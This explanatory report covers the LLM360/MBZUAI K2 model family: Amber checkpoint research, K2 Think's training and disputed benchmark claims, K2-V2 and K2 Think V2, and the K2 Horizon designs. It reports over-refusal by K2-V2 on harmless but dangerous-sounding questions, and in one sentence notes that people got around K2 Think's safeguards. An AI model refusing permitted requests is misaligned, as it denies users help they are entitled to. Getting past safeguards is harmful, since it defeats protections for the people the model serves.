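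Qian, Zhang and colleagues used all 360 Amber checkpoints in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024). They ran true and false statements through each checkpoint, recorded the network's internal activity and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity whether a statement was true. They did the same for toxic and harmless text and for three other distinctions. The classifiers improved early in pre-training and then levelled off, so the model's internal activity reflected these distinctions long before training ended.

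They then tried to use this to make AmberChat, the finished chat model, more truthful. They took the average difference in activity between truthful and untruthful text at the halfway checkpoint, and added it to AmberChat's activity as it wrote. The share of its answers that were both true and informative rose from 37 to 68 percent on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. However, the team had derived the adjustment from other questions in the same test, and the model got slightly worse at several other tasks. An adjustment taken from AmberChat itself reached 66 percent, so having the old checkpoint brought little practical benefit, and the finding about early learning is more valuable.

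Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also used Amber in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, which tested whether longer pre-training can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the training of Amber and two other models. Their main result comes from OLMo-1B, a fully open model from another lab. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did 2 to 3 percent worse on some tests than the 2.3-trillion-token version. They did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

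This study also ran into a limit of published checkpoints. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, as training goes on, so an early checkpoint differs from a late one in its learning rate as well as in how much text it has seen. Springer and colleagues could see an effect in the public checkpoints of a real model, but to separate these two factors and explain it, they had to run controlled experiments on models they trained themselves, with 15 to 90 million parameters.

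Other studies use Amber as one of several models for comparison. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025), which borrows from neuroscience to study learning, used 18 Amber checkpoints alongside checkpoints from OLMo and a Japanese project, matched as closely as possible by number of training tokens.

### Who can afford to use it?

Liu and colleagues argued for publishing the checkpoints and training data because most academic labs can't afford pre-training. If one group pays for a run and releases the records, others can study it without paying for another, though few may have the computers to work with hundreds of checkpoints and a trillion tokens.

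That is mostly true of Amber. A single modern GPU can run the model, and Qian and colleagues only had to run the 360 checkpoints, not train them. A little further training is also feasible. Liu and colleagues suggested testing a new data mix by restarting training from an intermediate checkpoint. At Amber's original speed, training on one block of 3.5 billion tokens would take a server with eight GPUs about two days. CrystalCoder would be the better choice for this because its optimizer states survive.

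Some researchers have found even a release of this size too much to work with. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) lists Amber's 360 checkpoints among the available options but uses smaller models, partly because analysing so many large checkpoints takes a lot of resources and partly because its software didn't support other models. *Amuro and Char* (2024) also uses a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, but it calls for developers to release more checkpoints.

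K2-65B is much harder to use. Each checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes, so the 140 published ones come to over 14 terabytes. LLM360 ran short of storage and uploaded only a third of the 360 from the main stage. For people without the equipment to use the checkpoints, the team built websites that show their answers to test questions and other prompts. Those answers are enough to follow the story of the oranges, but not to look inside the network as Qian and colleagues did. None of the outside studies described here used K2-65B. Although K2-65B matched Llama 2 and Amber is small and mediocre, Amber seems to have been more useful to other scientists so far.

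## How did K2 Think reason with a 32B model, and did its results hold up?

K2 Think is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. This lets it check its work and try another approach when one fails. On a hard competition problem, it typically writes more than 20,000 tokens. At its launch on 9 September 2025, MBZUAI claimed that K2 Think outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this within days, and they were right on the main points.

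Cheng and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and trained it on worked solutions, then on problems with checkable answers. They added a planner and a judge, and ran the system on fast hardware. They called the whole system K2-Think, but the download with the same name contains only the 32B model, and much of the dispute stems from that difference.

### Training the model to reason

The team began with supervised fine-tuning, training Qwen2.5-32B to imitate long reasoning traces written by other models. The traces came from AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, another group's public dataset, which pairs them with questions. Its examples cover mathematics, programming, science and general conversation.

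Most of the improvement came early in this stage. The fine-tuned model levelled off at about 79 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and about 72 percent on the 2025 edition.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on Guru, a dataset some of the same researchers had published three months earlier. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes Guru's 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. A verifier can check every answer by comparing it with a known solution, running the code or using a small model to judge whether two answers agree.

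The training algorithm, a variant of one called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. It then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The algorithm therefore makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. When a problem is too easy or too hard, all eight attempts can be correct or all eight wrong, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

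The Guru paper tested whether practice in one domain helps in others. Mathematics, code and science improved even when the practice problems came from other domains, presumably because Qwen had already seen a lot of such material in pre-training. Logic and simulation improved only when the training included them. This result was useful because most earlier open projects of this kind had used only mathematics or only code, and it holds regardless of how K2 Think compares with other companies' models.

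After reinforcement learning, K2 Think scored 86.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 77.7 percent on AIME 2025, roughly six or seven points higher than with fine-tuning alone. The gain was small because good fine-tuning had left less room for improvement. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, which started far lower, the AIME 2024 score rose by nearly 40 points.

The team also tried to save computing during reinforcement learning by limiting answers to 16,000 tokens at first and raising the limit to 32,000 later. The model did not recover the score it had before this training, probably because the short limit cut off the long reasoning it had just learned.

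### A plan and three attempts

Before K2 Think's 32B model answers a user's question, another language model picks out the main concepts and writes a short plan, which the system adds to the question. Cheng and colleagues call this "Plan-Before-You-Think". The 32B model then generates three answers, and a language model acting as judge compares them and picks one.

Extra attempts help because the model's answers vary. If it solves a given problem half the time, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The system benefits only if the judge selects the correct answer, so the real gain is smaller.

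Cheng and colleagues tested the plan and the three attempts separately on four sets of mathematics problems. The sets were the two AIME exams, 30 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament of February 2025 (HMMT), and the 173 hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection from olympiads and similar contests. They averaged each score over 16 runs. The last column below combines the four sets, counting each of the 263 problems equally. Its first three figures are calculated from the paper's scores.

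| Setup | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | All 263 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 32B model alone | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 | 63.6 |
| With a plan | 85.2 | 81.0 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
| With the best of three answers | 90.8 | 81.2 | 71.2 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| With both | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 | 68.0 |

Choosing among three answers helped slightly more than planning overall, and the two together added 4.4 points. Planning slightly lowered the score on AIME 2024 but raised it on AIME 2025 almost as much as the full system did. One problem in a set of 30 is worth 3.3 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, the comparison is fair because it runs the same trained model on the same problems with and without each aid.

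Planning also shortened the answers. On the six tests where Cheng and colleagues reported lengths, the full system's final answers were 2 to 12 percent shorter than those of the trained model alone. The team presented this as a saving in tokens and described K2 Think as more token-efficient than Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. But the count covers only the final response, which averaged about 24,000 tokens on AIME 2025. Three attempts of that length would take about 73,000 tokens, before counting the planner and the judge. Qwen3-235B-A22B used about 35,000 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B about 19,000.

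### Making it fast

Generating three long answers would keep a user waiting on ordinary hardware, so the team also worked on speed. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses at once, which takes about as long as generating one token. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then continues from there. When done properly, this speeds up generation without changing the quality of the output.

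The Cerebras processor addresses another bottleneck, which is reading the model's parameters from memory. A chip has to read all of them to generate each token, and on a GPU this takes most of the time. Cerebras puts large amounts of memory on the same wafer as the processing circuits, so the parameters travel a much shorter distance.

K2 Think's model card, also by Cheng and colleagues, reports about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras, compared with about 200 on a typical cloud service. At those speeds, a 32,000-token answer would take 16 seconds instead of 160. The comparison combines the two techniques, so it does not show how much each contributed. The faster speed applies to the hosted service, and people who run the published model on their own GPUs get the usual speed.

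G42, a partner in K2 Think's launch, also supplied what the acknowledgements call "essential computational infrastructure" for the project, along with expertise in evaluation and safety.

### The launch claims

Xing told The National that in internal tests K2 Think had matched DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS, which he considered the two best open reasoning models. VentureBeat's *K2 Think arrives from UAE as world's fastest open source AI model* quoted broader claims, including "most advanced open-source AI reasoning system ever created". Soon after the system's public release, people reported ways around its safeguards.

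The claims rested on these scores, in percent, which Cheng and colleagues reported in September 2025. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | All mathematics | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think (full system) | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.1 |
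| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 87.1 | 82.7 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 | 57.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.9 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 41.5 | 52.5 | 73.2 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.6 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 67.2 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.9 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 53.2 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 94.8 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 86.0 |

All of these scores are now out of date. GPT-5.2 later scored 99.0 percent on AIME 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*, so the test is no longer useful for comparing the best models.

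Even if the table's scores are accurate, they support a narrower claim than MBZUAI's. K2 Think led the table's open models only on Omni-MATH-HARD and the combined mathematics score. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B both beat it on LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.

The "20X larger" comparison refers to total parameters. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion, about 21 times as many as K2 Think, but it is a mixture of experts that uses only 37 billion per token. K2 Think is dense and uses all 32 billion, so the two models do nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token. K2 Think needs much less memory than DeepSeek V3.1, which is a real advantage. It has no such advantage over GPT-OSS 120B, because OpenAI published that model's weights in a compressed form that takes up about as much memory as K2 Think. GPT-OSS 120B also has only about 5 billion active parameters, so K2 Think does several times as much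 arithmetic per token.

### The ETH Zurich critique

SRI Lab, a group at ETH Zurich, criticized K2 Think in a blog post, *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think* (2025). The lab runs MathArena, a website that tests models on new mathematics competitions soon after they take place. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *MathArena* that models may have memorized problems from older competitions that are on the internet, and found signs of this on AIME 2024 for most leading models. Cheng and colleagues had taken their HMMT problems from MathArena.

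Its most serious finding was that the training data contained test problems. Guru and the fine-tuning data both included problems from DeepScaleR, which included problems from Omni-MATH. The lab searched for closely matching text and found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD test problems in K2 Think's training data. About 22 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems were also in the fine-tuning data. The dataset's creators had removed programming problems from after October 2024 so that others could test on them, but Cheng and colleagues tested on problems going back to July.

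The lab added that the K2 Think team should have known about the Omni-MATH problems, since many of its members had also worked on Guru. The two papers share several authors, including their first author, Zhoujun Cheng. This overlap makes the mistake harder to excuse, but it is not evidence that anyone included the problems on purpose.

The combined mathematics score made matters worse because Omni-MATH-HARD supplies 173 of the 263 problems, or 66 percent of the score on which the main claim rested. Weighting the four tests equally changes the order, with GPT-OSS 120B averaging 78.5, DeepSeek V3.1 77.8 and K2 Think 76.6. K2 Think scored below DeepSeek on the three tests other than Omni-MATH-HARD. It beat GPT-OSS 120B only on Omni-MATH-HARD and on AIME 2024, a test MathArena had found to be compromised for many models.

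The lab next objected that K2 Think's scores came from the best of three answers, while every rival gave one. Any of those rivals could have used the same method, and would probably have improved too. In Cheng and colleagues' own measurements, K2 Think's combined score drops from 68.0 to 63.6 without the plan and the extra attempts, below both DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Without them, it also falls behind OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B on all four mathematics tests. NVIDIA had released that model two months earlier, and it is the same size and comes from the same Qwen2.5 family.

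The planner and the judge were also language models, and Cheng and colleagues did not specify which ones or how large they were. Researchers at ETH Zurich argued that this undercut the claim to have matched leading models with 32 billion parameters. They were right. The size of the outside models has to count towards the size of the system, because a strong planner can do part of the reasoning and a strong judge can recognise a correct answer that the small model would not have chosen.

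### Were the rivals' scores too low?

The lab also accused the K2 Think team of understating its competitors' performance. GPT-OSS has settings for how long it reasons, and the lab concluded that the team had used medium effort instead of the high effort OpenAI recommends for such tests. For Qwen3, the team seemed to have used the original models from spring 2025, although Alibaba had released much better versions in July.

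The figures below for GPT-OSS and Qwen3 come from their developers, OpenAI and Alibaba, and are mostly higher than those in the K2 Think comparison.

| Model and test | Score from Cheng and colleagues | Developer's own score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 77.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, GPQA-Diamond | 65.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 58.1 | 70.9 (July version: 85.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, HMMT 2025 | 23.5 | 49.8 (July version: 71.4) |

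Some difference from published scores is normal, because developers have reasons to choose flattering settings. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same sampling settings and a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer, which is a defensible way to compare models. But those settings hardly explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B got less than half of its published score on HMMT. A gap that large suggests a fault in the test setup, and the team should have looked into it before publishing.

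Cheng and colleagues also make an error in their discussion of LiveCodeBench. They write that K2 Think, at 64.0, significantly outperformed GPT-OSS 20B, at 42.2, but their table gives 42.2 as the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B. GPT-OSS 20B scored 73.2, which is 9.2 points above K2 Think.

SRI Lab then ran the models itself on MathArena's 2025 competitions, using each developer's recommended settings. It found K2 Think competent, but well short of GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, and behind even GPT-OSS 20B. In the K2 Think team's comparison, GPT-OSS 20B had trailed K2 Think by more than 15 points on the combined mathematics score. SRI Lab's comparison removed K2 Think's extra help, gave GPT-OSS more time to reason and left out the contaminated problems, which makes the reversal less surprising.

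### Which criticisms stand?

The K2 Think team does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply. As of July 2026, the model card still listed the launch scores without a correction. It labels them "pass@1", which usually means the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and doesn't mention the planner or the judge. Someone who downloads the model and asks it each AIME 2025 question once should therefore expect about 78 percent, not the 81 on the card.

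In the team's defence, its paper describes K2-Think as a system from the start, discloses the three attempts and reports the model's scores without them. People who used the website used the whole system, so its performance was relevant to them. But this doesn't justify comparing its results with single answers from other models, or claiming that 32 billion parameters were enough.

The overlap with the test data is also decisive against K2 Think's claim to lead the field, at least on Omni-MATH-HARD and LiveCodeBench. A test can't support that claim when half its problems are in the training data. The overlap doesn't show how many points K2 Think gained, since a model can train on a problem and still get it wrong. Rivals may also have trained on some of the same public problems. Nemotron, for instance, does unusually well on Omni-MATH-HARD compared with its other results.

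The complaint about rivals' scores is well founded for Qwen3. The evidence on GPT-OSS also supports it, but less strongly, because a gap of three to six points on one science test could have several causes.

In the original paper, the results on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 best show what the training achieved. Both contests took place after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so the base model could not have memorised them. The trained model by itself scored 77.7 percent on AIME, five points behind Nemotron, and 66.5 percent on HMMT, close to Nemotron's score. That was a respectable result for a university lab using public data, but far from a breakthrough in efficiency.

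For K2 Think V2, MBZUAI filtered Guru again and removed problems that overlapped with its evaluation tests. The V2 model card no longer lists Omni-MATH-HARD or LiveCodeBench among its benchmarks.

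## What changed with K2-V2 and K2 Think V2?

IFM built K2 Think by post-training another developer's base model. On 5 December 2025, it released its own base model, K2-V2, a dense model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, designed as a foundation for reasoning models. Seven weeks later, IFM released K2 Think V2, a version of K2-V2 further trained with reinforcement learning, which it called "fully sovereign".

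The main change from K2 Think was that the model learned to reason earlier in training. K2 Think's base model, Qwen2.5-32B, had been trained on few long chains of reasoning before the K2 Think team fine-tuned it. IFM included them in K2-V2's mid-training, on the theory that a model that already planned, checked its work and backtracked would gain more from reinforcement learning later.

### Mostly human text at first

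IFM kept pre-training conventional. According to *K2-V2*, the team trained on 12.25 trillion tokens of mostly natural text, to ground the model in how people write. English web pages made up about 52 percent of the mix, and web pages with questions and answers added at the end made up another 16 percent. Code made up 8 percent, scientific papers 4, mathematics 3 and Arabic 2, with smaller amounts of Wikipedia, court opinions, patents and forum posts. The published shares add up to 88 percent, so the list must be incomplete or contain a mistake.

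A small model from the French company Mistral wrote the questions and answers. The team had another model check those for 8,000 pages, and it rated more than 95 percent as supported by the page.

The team used TxT360's copy counts to decide how often to repeat each web page. Pages with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and pages with more than a thousand got 10. The heaviest weight therefore goes to boilerplate such as disclaimers, but pages in that group make up less than 0.01 percent of the mix.

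Before the main run, the team used a model with 257 million parameters to test how far to lower the learning rate by the end of training. Lowering it to zero gave a slightly better loss (2.815) than stopping at a tenth of the peak (2.845). In the main run, the parameters almost stopped changing once the rate fell below 1 percent of its peak, a problem that such a small pilot could not have shown. The team suspected that the adjustments had become too small for the computer's number format, and held the rate at 1 percent of its peak.

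### Teaching reasoning in mid-training

Mid-training added 2.7 trillion tokens in four stages. The team collected more than 250 million mathematics problems, from simple arithmetic to much harder questions, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write solutions that included their reasoning. It also added an NVIDIA dataset of mathematics, code and science problems with solutions by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

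To teach reasoning outside mathematics, the team wrote templates for over 100 "reasoning behaviours" and applied them to questions from real users. One template consists of a quick intuitive answer, a careful analysis, and an attempt to reconcile the two. Its output for "How do I have an epic water fight?" began with a first thought about water guns, followed by a plan covering location, teams, rules and safety.

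The table shows how scores changed, in percent. Qwen2.5-72B is the base version of an Alibaba model of about the same size.

| Checkpoint | Tokens in stage | Context window | MMLU | MATH | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 12.25 trillion | 8K | 74.3 | 27.8 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Mid-training stage 1 | 1.77 trillion | 8K | 74.4 | 38.2 | 31.3 | 17.6 |
| Stage 2 | 0.59 trillion | 64K | 73.5 | 41.1 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
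| Stage 3 | 0.23 trillion | 128K | 75.0 | 94.7 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| Stage 4 | 0.13 trillion | 512K | 75.2 | 91.4 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | | | 86.1 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 1.7 |

General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly changed, and K2-V2 stayed 11 points behind Qwen. Reasoning improved greatly, and the base model solved half of a competition exam, a strong result for a model not yet trained to answer questions.

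Some of the improvement comes from how the model writes its answers, though. The MATH score more than doubled in stage 3, and the team interprets such sudden jumps as changes in output style rather than new knowledge. Scores also depend on the prompt. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the stage 3 checkpoint scored 79.4 with a standard prompt and 93.6 with one that asked it to reason first. Comparing 93.6 with the 68.0 that the main results list for the model before mid-training gives a gain of about 26 points, but that earlier model scored 78.1 with the reasoning prompt, so the real gain was about 15 points.

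The model got worse at mathematics in the fourth stage. The team could find little reasoning data longer than 128,000 tokens, so it relied on books and code. The text of *K2-V2* attributes scores of 93.6 on GSM8K and 94.7 on MATH to the final checkpoint, but the paper's table shows that both are from stage 3. MBZUAI repeated the mistake in its announcement.

In one test, the team asked the model to explain quantum entanglement to a child, a high-school student and a physics graduate. The stage 3 model gave all three explanations. The stage 4 model went back and forth between magic dice, teddy bears, socks and gloves, and never answered.

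The longer context window worked, at least up to the 128,000 tokens the team tested. On RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining facts in long texts, the score at that length rose from 12.0 after stage 2 to 74.6 after stage 4. Long-context performance also depended on the base frequency of the model's position encoding, which determines how well the model can tell distant positions apart. Performance dropped when the team tried a base frequency of 1 million in stage 3 and recovered at 10 million. The team expects weaker results near the full 512,000 tokens because natural documents of that length are rare.

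Because K2 Think's tests had been contaminated, there was an obvious reason to doubt the AIME result. The team therefore gave K2-V2 the beginnings of AIME questions and counted how often it completed the next sentence exactly. It did so for 14 percent of sentences from the 2025 exam, compared with 23 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, and most of the matches were standard closing sentences about the form of the answer. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the test would miss a problem that the model had seen in different words.

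### Three levels of effort

The team then fine-tuned K2-V2 on TxT360-3efforts, a dataset of about 10 million examples. To build it, the team collected questions on mathematics, code, science, everyday conversation and other subjects, and used GPT-OSS-120B to write most of the answers at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each level's reasoning starts with a different marker, so the user can choose how long K2-V2 reasons. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same kind of variable-effort training. Other developers, including Alibaba, had released separate models for quick answers and long reasoning.

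GPT-OSS-120B also played both teacher and student in some conversations. The teacher had the solution to a problem and was instructed not to reveal it, and the student had to work the problem out from the teacher's hints. The team trained K2-V2 as the student on some of these conversations and as the teacher on others, so it would learn to criticise a user's work and refuse requests for the answer.

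The resulting model, K2-V2 Instruct, had these scores in IFM's tests:

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench v6 | LongBench V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2, low effort | 27.3 | 19.0 | 48.5 | 65.3 | 39.9 | 40.7 |
| K2-V2, medium | 62.0 | 45.6 | 60.6 | 73.3 | 51.3 | 41.3 |
| K2-V2, high | 80.2 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.2 | 9.8 | 50.5 | 71.6 | 36.7 | 47.2 |
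| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 88.8 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 72.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 87.9 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 49.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think (32B) | 73.3 | 50.8 | 59.8 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 47.1 |

More effort helps most on hard problems. On GSM8K, the model scored 92.4 at low effort, and high effort added only 2.4 points. For calling software tools, medium effort worked best, perhaps because most of the tool examples contained no reasoning.

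IFM said that K2-V2 outperforms Qwen2.5-72B and approaches Qwen3-235B. At high effort, K2-V2 beat Qwen2.5-72B on 11 of the 12 tests in the full comparison, losing only on LongBench V2, a test of questions about long documents. But Qwen2.5-72B is an older model that does not write long chains of reasoning. With K2-V2 at low effort, which is a fairer comparison, each model won six tests. At high effort, K2-V2 lost to Qwen3-235B on ten of the 12 tests, usually by a clear margin, so "approaches" is generous. IFM's *K2-V2-Instruct* page also shows a leaderboard score of 65.7 on GPQA-Diamond, below the 69.3 that IFM itself reported.

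K2-V2 was arguably the best fully open model. It scored well above Olmo 3 Think in competition mathematics and science, though Olmo has fewer than half as many parameters and did better on several coding tests. GPT-OSS-120B, an American open-weight model, beat K2-V2 on eight of the 12 tests and generated much of its training data, but a post by MBZUAI, also titled *K2-V2*, still called K2-V2 the only high-performance open model in the West.

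### Does early reasoning help reinforcement learning?

Because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, IFM measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

K2-V2 solved no AIME 2025 problems before mid-training, but its pass@64 was above 80 percent by the end. The base versions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, which had little or no reasoning data in mid-training as far as IFM knows, scored low even with 64 attempts. After fine-tuning, K2-V2's pass@k still rose with more attempts in mathematics, code and instruction following, which IFM took as a sign that reinforcement learning could improve the model further.

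This shows that K2-V2 was a workable starting point, but pass@64 overstates its promise. If the model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, its pass@64 is 73 percent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. With eight attempts, a realistic number for training, that chance is only 15 percent.

It also doesn't show that mid-training is the right place for the reasoning data. To show that, IFM would have had to train a second model that got the same data only in fine-tuning, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both models. *K2-V2* reports no such experiment and no reinforcement learning. It relies on other researchers' earlier work, including a study that found certain reasoning habits useful for later training on number puzzles. The intermediate checkpoints and the data are public, so another lab could run the comparison if it had the computers to train a 70-billion-parameter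 model.

### From K2-V2 to K2 Think V2

K2 Think V2 is K2-V2 Instruct after two rounds of reinforcement learning at the high effort setting. The team filtered Guru again, added science questions from NVIDIA's Nemotron data, selected problems by their difficulty for K2-V2, and removed any that overlapped with the fine-tuning data.

According to MBZUAI, the first round ran for about 200 steps with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, and the second for 50 steps with up to 64,000. The first K2 Think had never recovered from an early limit of 16,000 tokens. The team also raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 1.2. This made the attempts more varied, and was about as high as K2-V2 could go before its scores collapsed. Each batch of attempts came from the current version of the model, because learning from an older version's attempts can make training unstable.

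K2 Think V2 scored 90.4 percent on AIME 2025, 84.8 on HMMT 2025 and 73.0 on GPQA-Diamond, according to MBZUAI's model card. These scores are averages over 16 runs, and the card's instructions are for running the model alone, without the outside planner and judge that inflated the first K2 Think's results. K2 Think V2 beat K2-V2 Instruct by 10 points on AIME, 13 on HMMT and 4 on GPQA-Diamond. On AIME it also beat GPT-OSS-120B, the model that generated most of its fine-tuning answers, but by less than one problem out of 30.

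The first K2 Think had gained only about six points on AIME 2025 from reinforcement learning. K2 Think V2's larger gain fits IFM's theory, but the base model, the problems and the length limits had also changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of specialist knowledge, K2 Think V2 scored 9.5 percent.

The independent firm Artificial Analysis also tested the model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of factual knowledge, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. To calculate a model's hallucination rate, the firm takes the questions the model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. MBZUAI reported that this rate fell from 89 percent for K2-V2 to 52 percent for K2 Think V2.

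Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions. At the first rate it would get 71 of the other 80 wrong, and at the second 42. It answers the same number correctly in both cases, but at the second rate it declines to answer more often. The improvement is surprising because the published recipe contains no obvious reward for admitting ignorance, and MBZUAI does not explain it. The drop to 52 percent was large, but it started from a poor rate, and the lowest rate on a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 17 percent.

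Artificial Analysis's score for reasoning over long texts also rose, from 33 to 53 percent. The score on its Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests in version 4.0, rose by only 4 points. MBZUAI acknowledged that K2 Think V2 had no special training for using tools, which several of those tests require.

MBZUAI reports that safety also improved. K2-V2 had responded as desired to 86 percent of 14,700 test prompts, but it refused too much. On one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program, only 11 percent of its responses were acceptable. MBZUAI says K2 Think V2 fixed this. The new model remained weakest on protecting personal data and physical safety, where it scored 83 percent and MBZUAI rated the risk "critical".

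### How sovereign is it?

MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "100% sovereign" and said that IFM had curated all of the model's training data. MBZUAI and its partners advertised a "Truly Independent Data Pipeline" in their press release. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *MBZUAI Unveils K2 Think V2* described the launch as a step towards "end-to-end sovereign AI infrastructure".

K2 Think V2 can reasonably be called sovereign, because IFM started with random parameters, chose the data, and ran every stage of training itself. The first K2 Think was built on a model whose training data only Alibaba knew. IFM can now look up what data the model was trained on, go back to any published checkpoint and train it differently, and no foreign company can switch the model off or change its terms.

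"Independent" is harder to defend, because other labs' models wrote training data for K2-V2 at every stage.

| Stage | What other labs' models wrote | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Questions and answers about web pages | Mistral-7B-Instruct (Mistral, France) |
| Mid-training | Solutions to mathematics problems, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba, China), GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI, US) |
| Mid-training | Solutions in NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, China) |
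| Mid-training | Examples of reasoning behaviours | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Most of the answers | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) |

IFM curated this data by selecting, filtering and arranging it, but much of what K2-V2 learned about reasoning came from American and Chinese models. The teacher model's style was so evident in the fine-tuning examples that the team had to delete phrases such as "Now to answer as ChatGPT". Deleting such phrases can't remove the teacher's errors or its tendencies in what it refuses.

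In IFM's defence, learning from other models is common practice, and here it was legal. GPT-OSS-120B has an Apache 2.0 licence, according to LM Studio's *gpt oss 120b* (2025), and the team excluded mathematics data written by commercial models whose terms might have forbidden its use. OpenAI can't withdraw weights that IFM has already downloaded. IFM could use K2 Think V2 as the teacher for its next model, but K2 Think V2 trails the best open models, which would probably limit what the new model learned. As long as IFM wants better teachers, it depends on other labs continuing to publish their models.

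It also depends on American chips, as it did for its earlier models. K2 Think V2 can therefore reasonably be called "sovereign" in the sense that the UAE can run, inspect, change and retrain it without anyone's permission, although the country couldn't have built the model without the United States and China. Because IFM published the weights and the recipe, any other government with enough computers can have nearly the same control over the model. The rights to the data are less clear. The European Open Source AI Index lists the code and models under Apache 2.0 but describes the licensing of the datasets as "complicated".

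## How are the six K2 Horizon models built?

All six K2 Horizon models are Transformers, the standard design for language models. A Transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. IFM added three components of its own to this design and developed Uno, a method for generating several tokens at once, but the flagship model uses none of these four.

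The parameter counts in the table come from *K2-Horizon* and exclude the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back. Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. The information on intended devices comes from MBZUAI's launch announcement.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Layers | Width | Experts in each sparse layer | Context window | Intended device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
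| 0.9B | 0.9B | 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 | None | 128K | Watches and glasses |
| 3.7B | 3.8B | 3.8B | 36 | 2,560 | None | 512K | Phones |
| 7B | 6.9B | 6.9B | 36 | 4,096 | None | 512K | Phones |
| 32B | 32.2B | 32.2B | 64 | 5,120 | None | 512K | Laptops and on-premise servers |
| 36B-A4B | 36.2B | 4.7B | 48 | 2,560 | 100, of which 8 run, plus 1 that always runs | 512K | On-premise servers |
| 375B-A23B | 376.1B | 23.6B | 61 | 6,144 | 192, of which 8 run, plus 1 that always runs | 512K | Servers of large companies |

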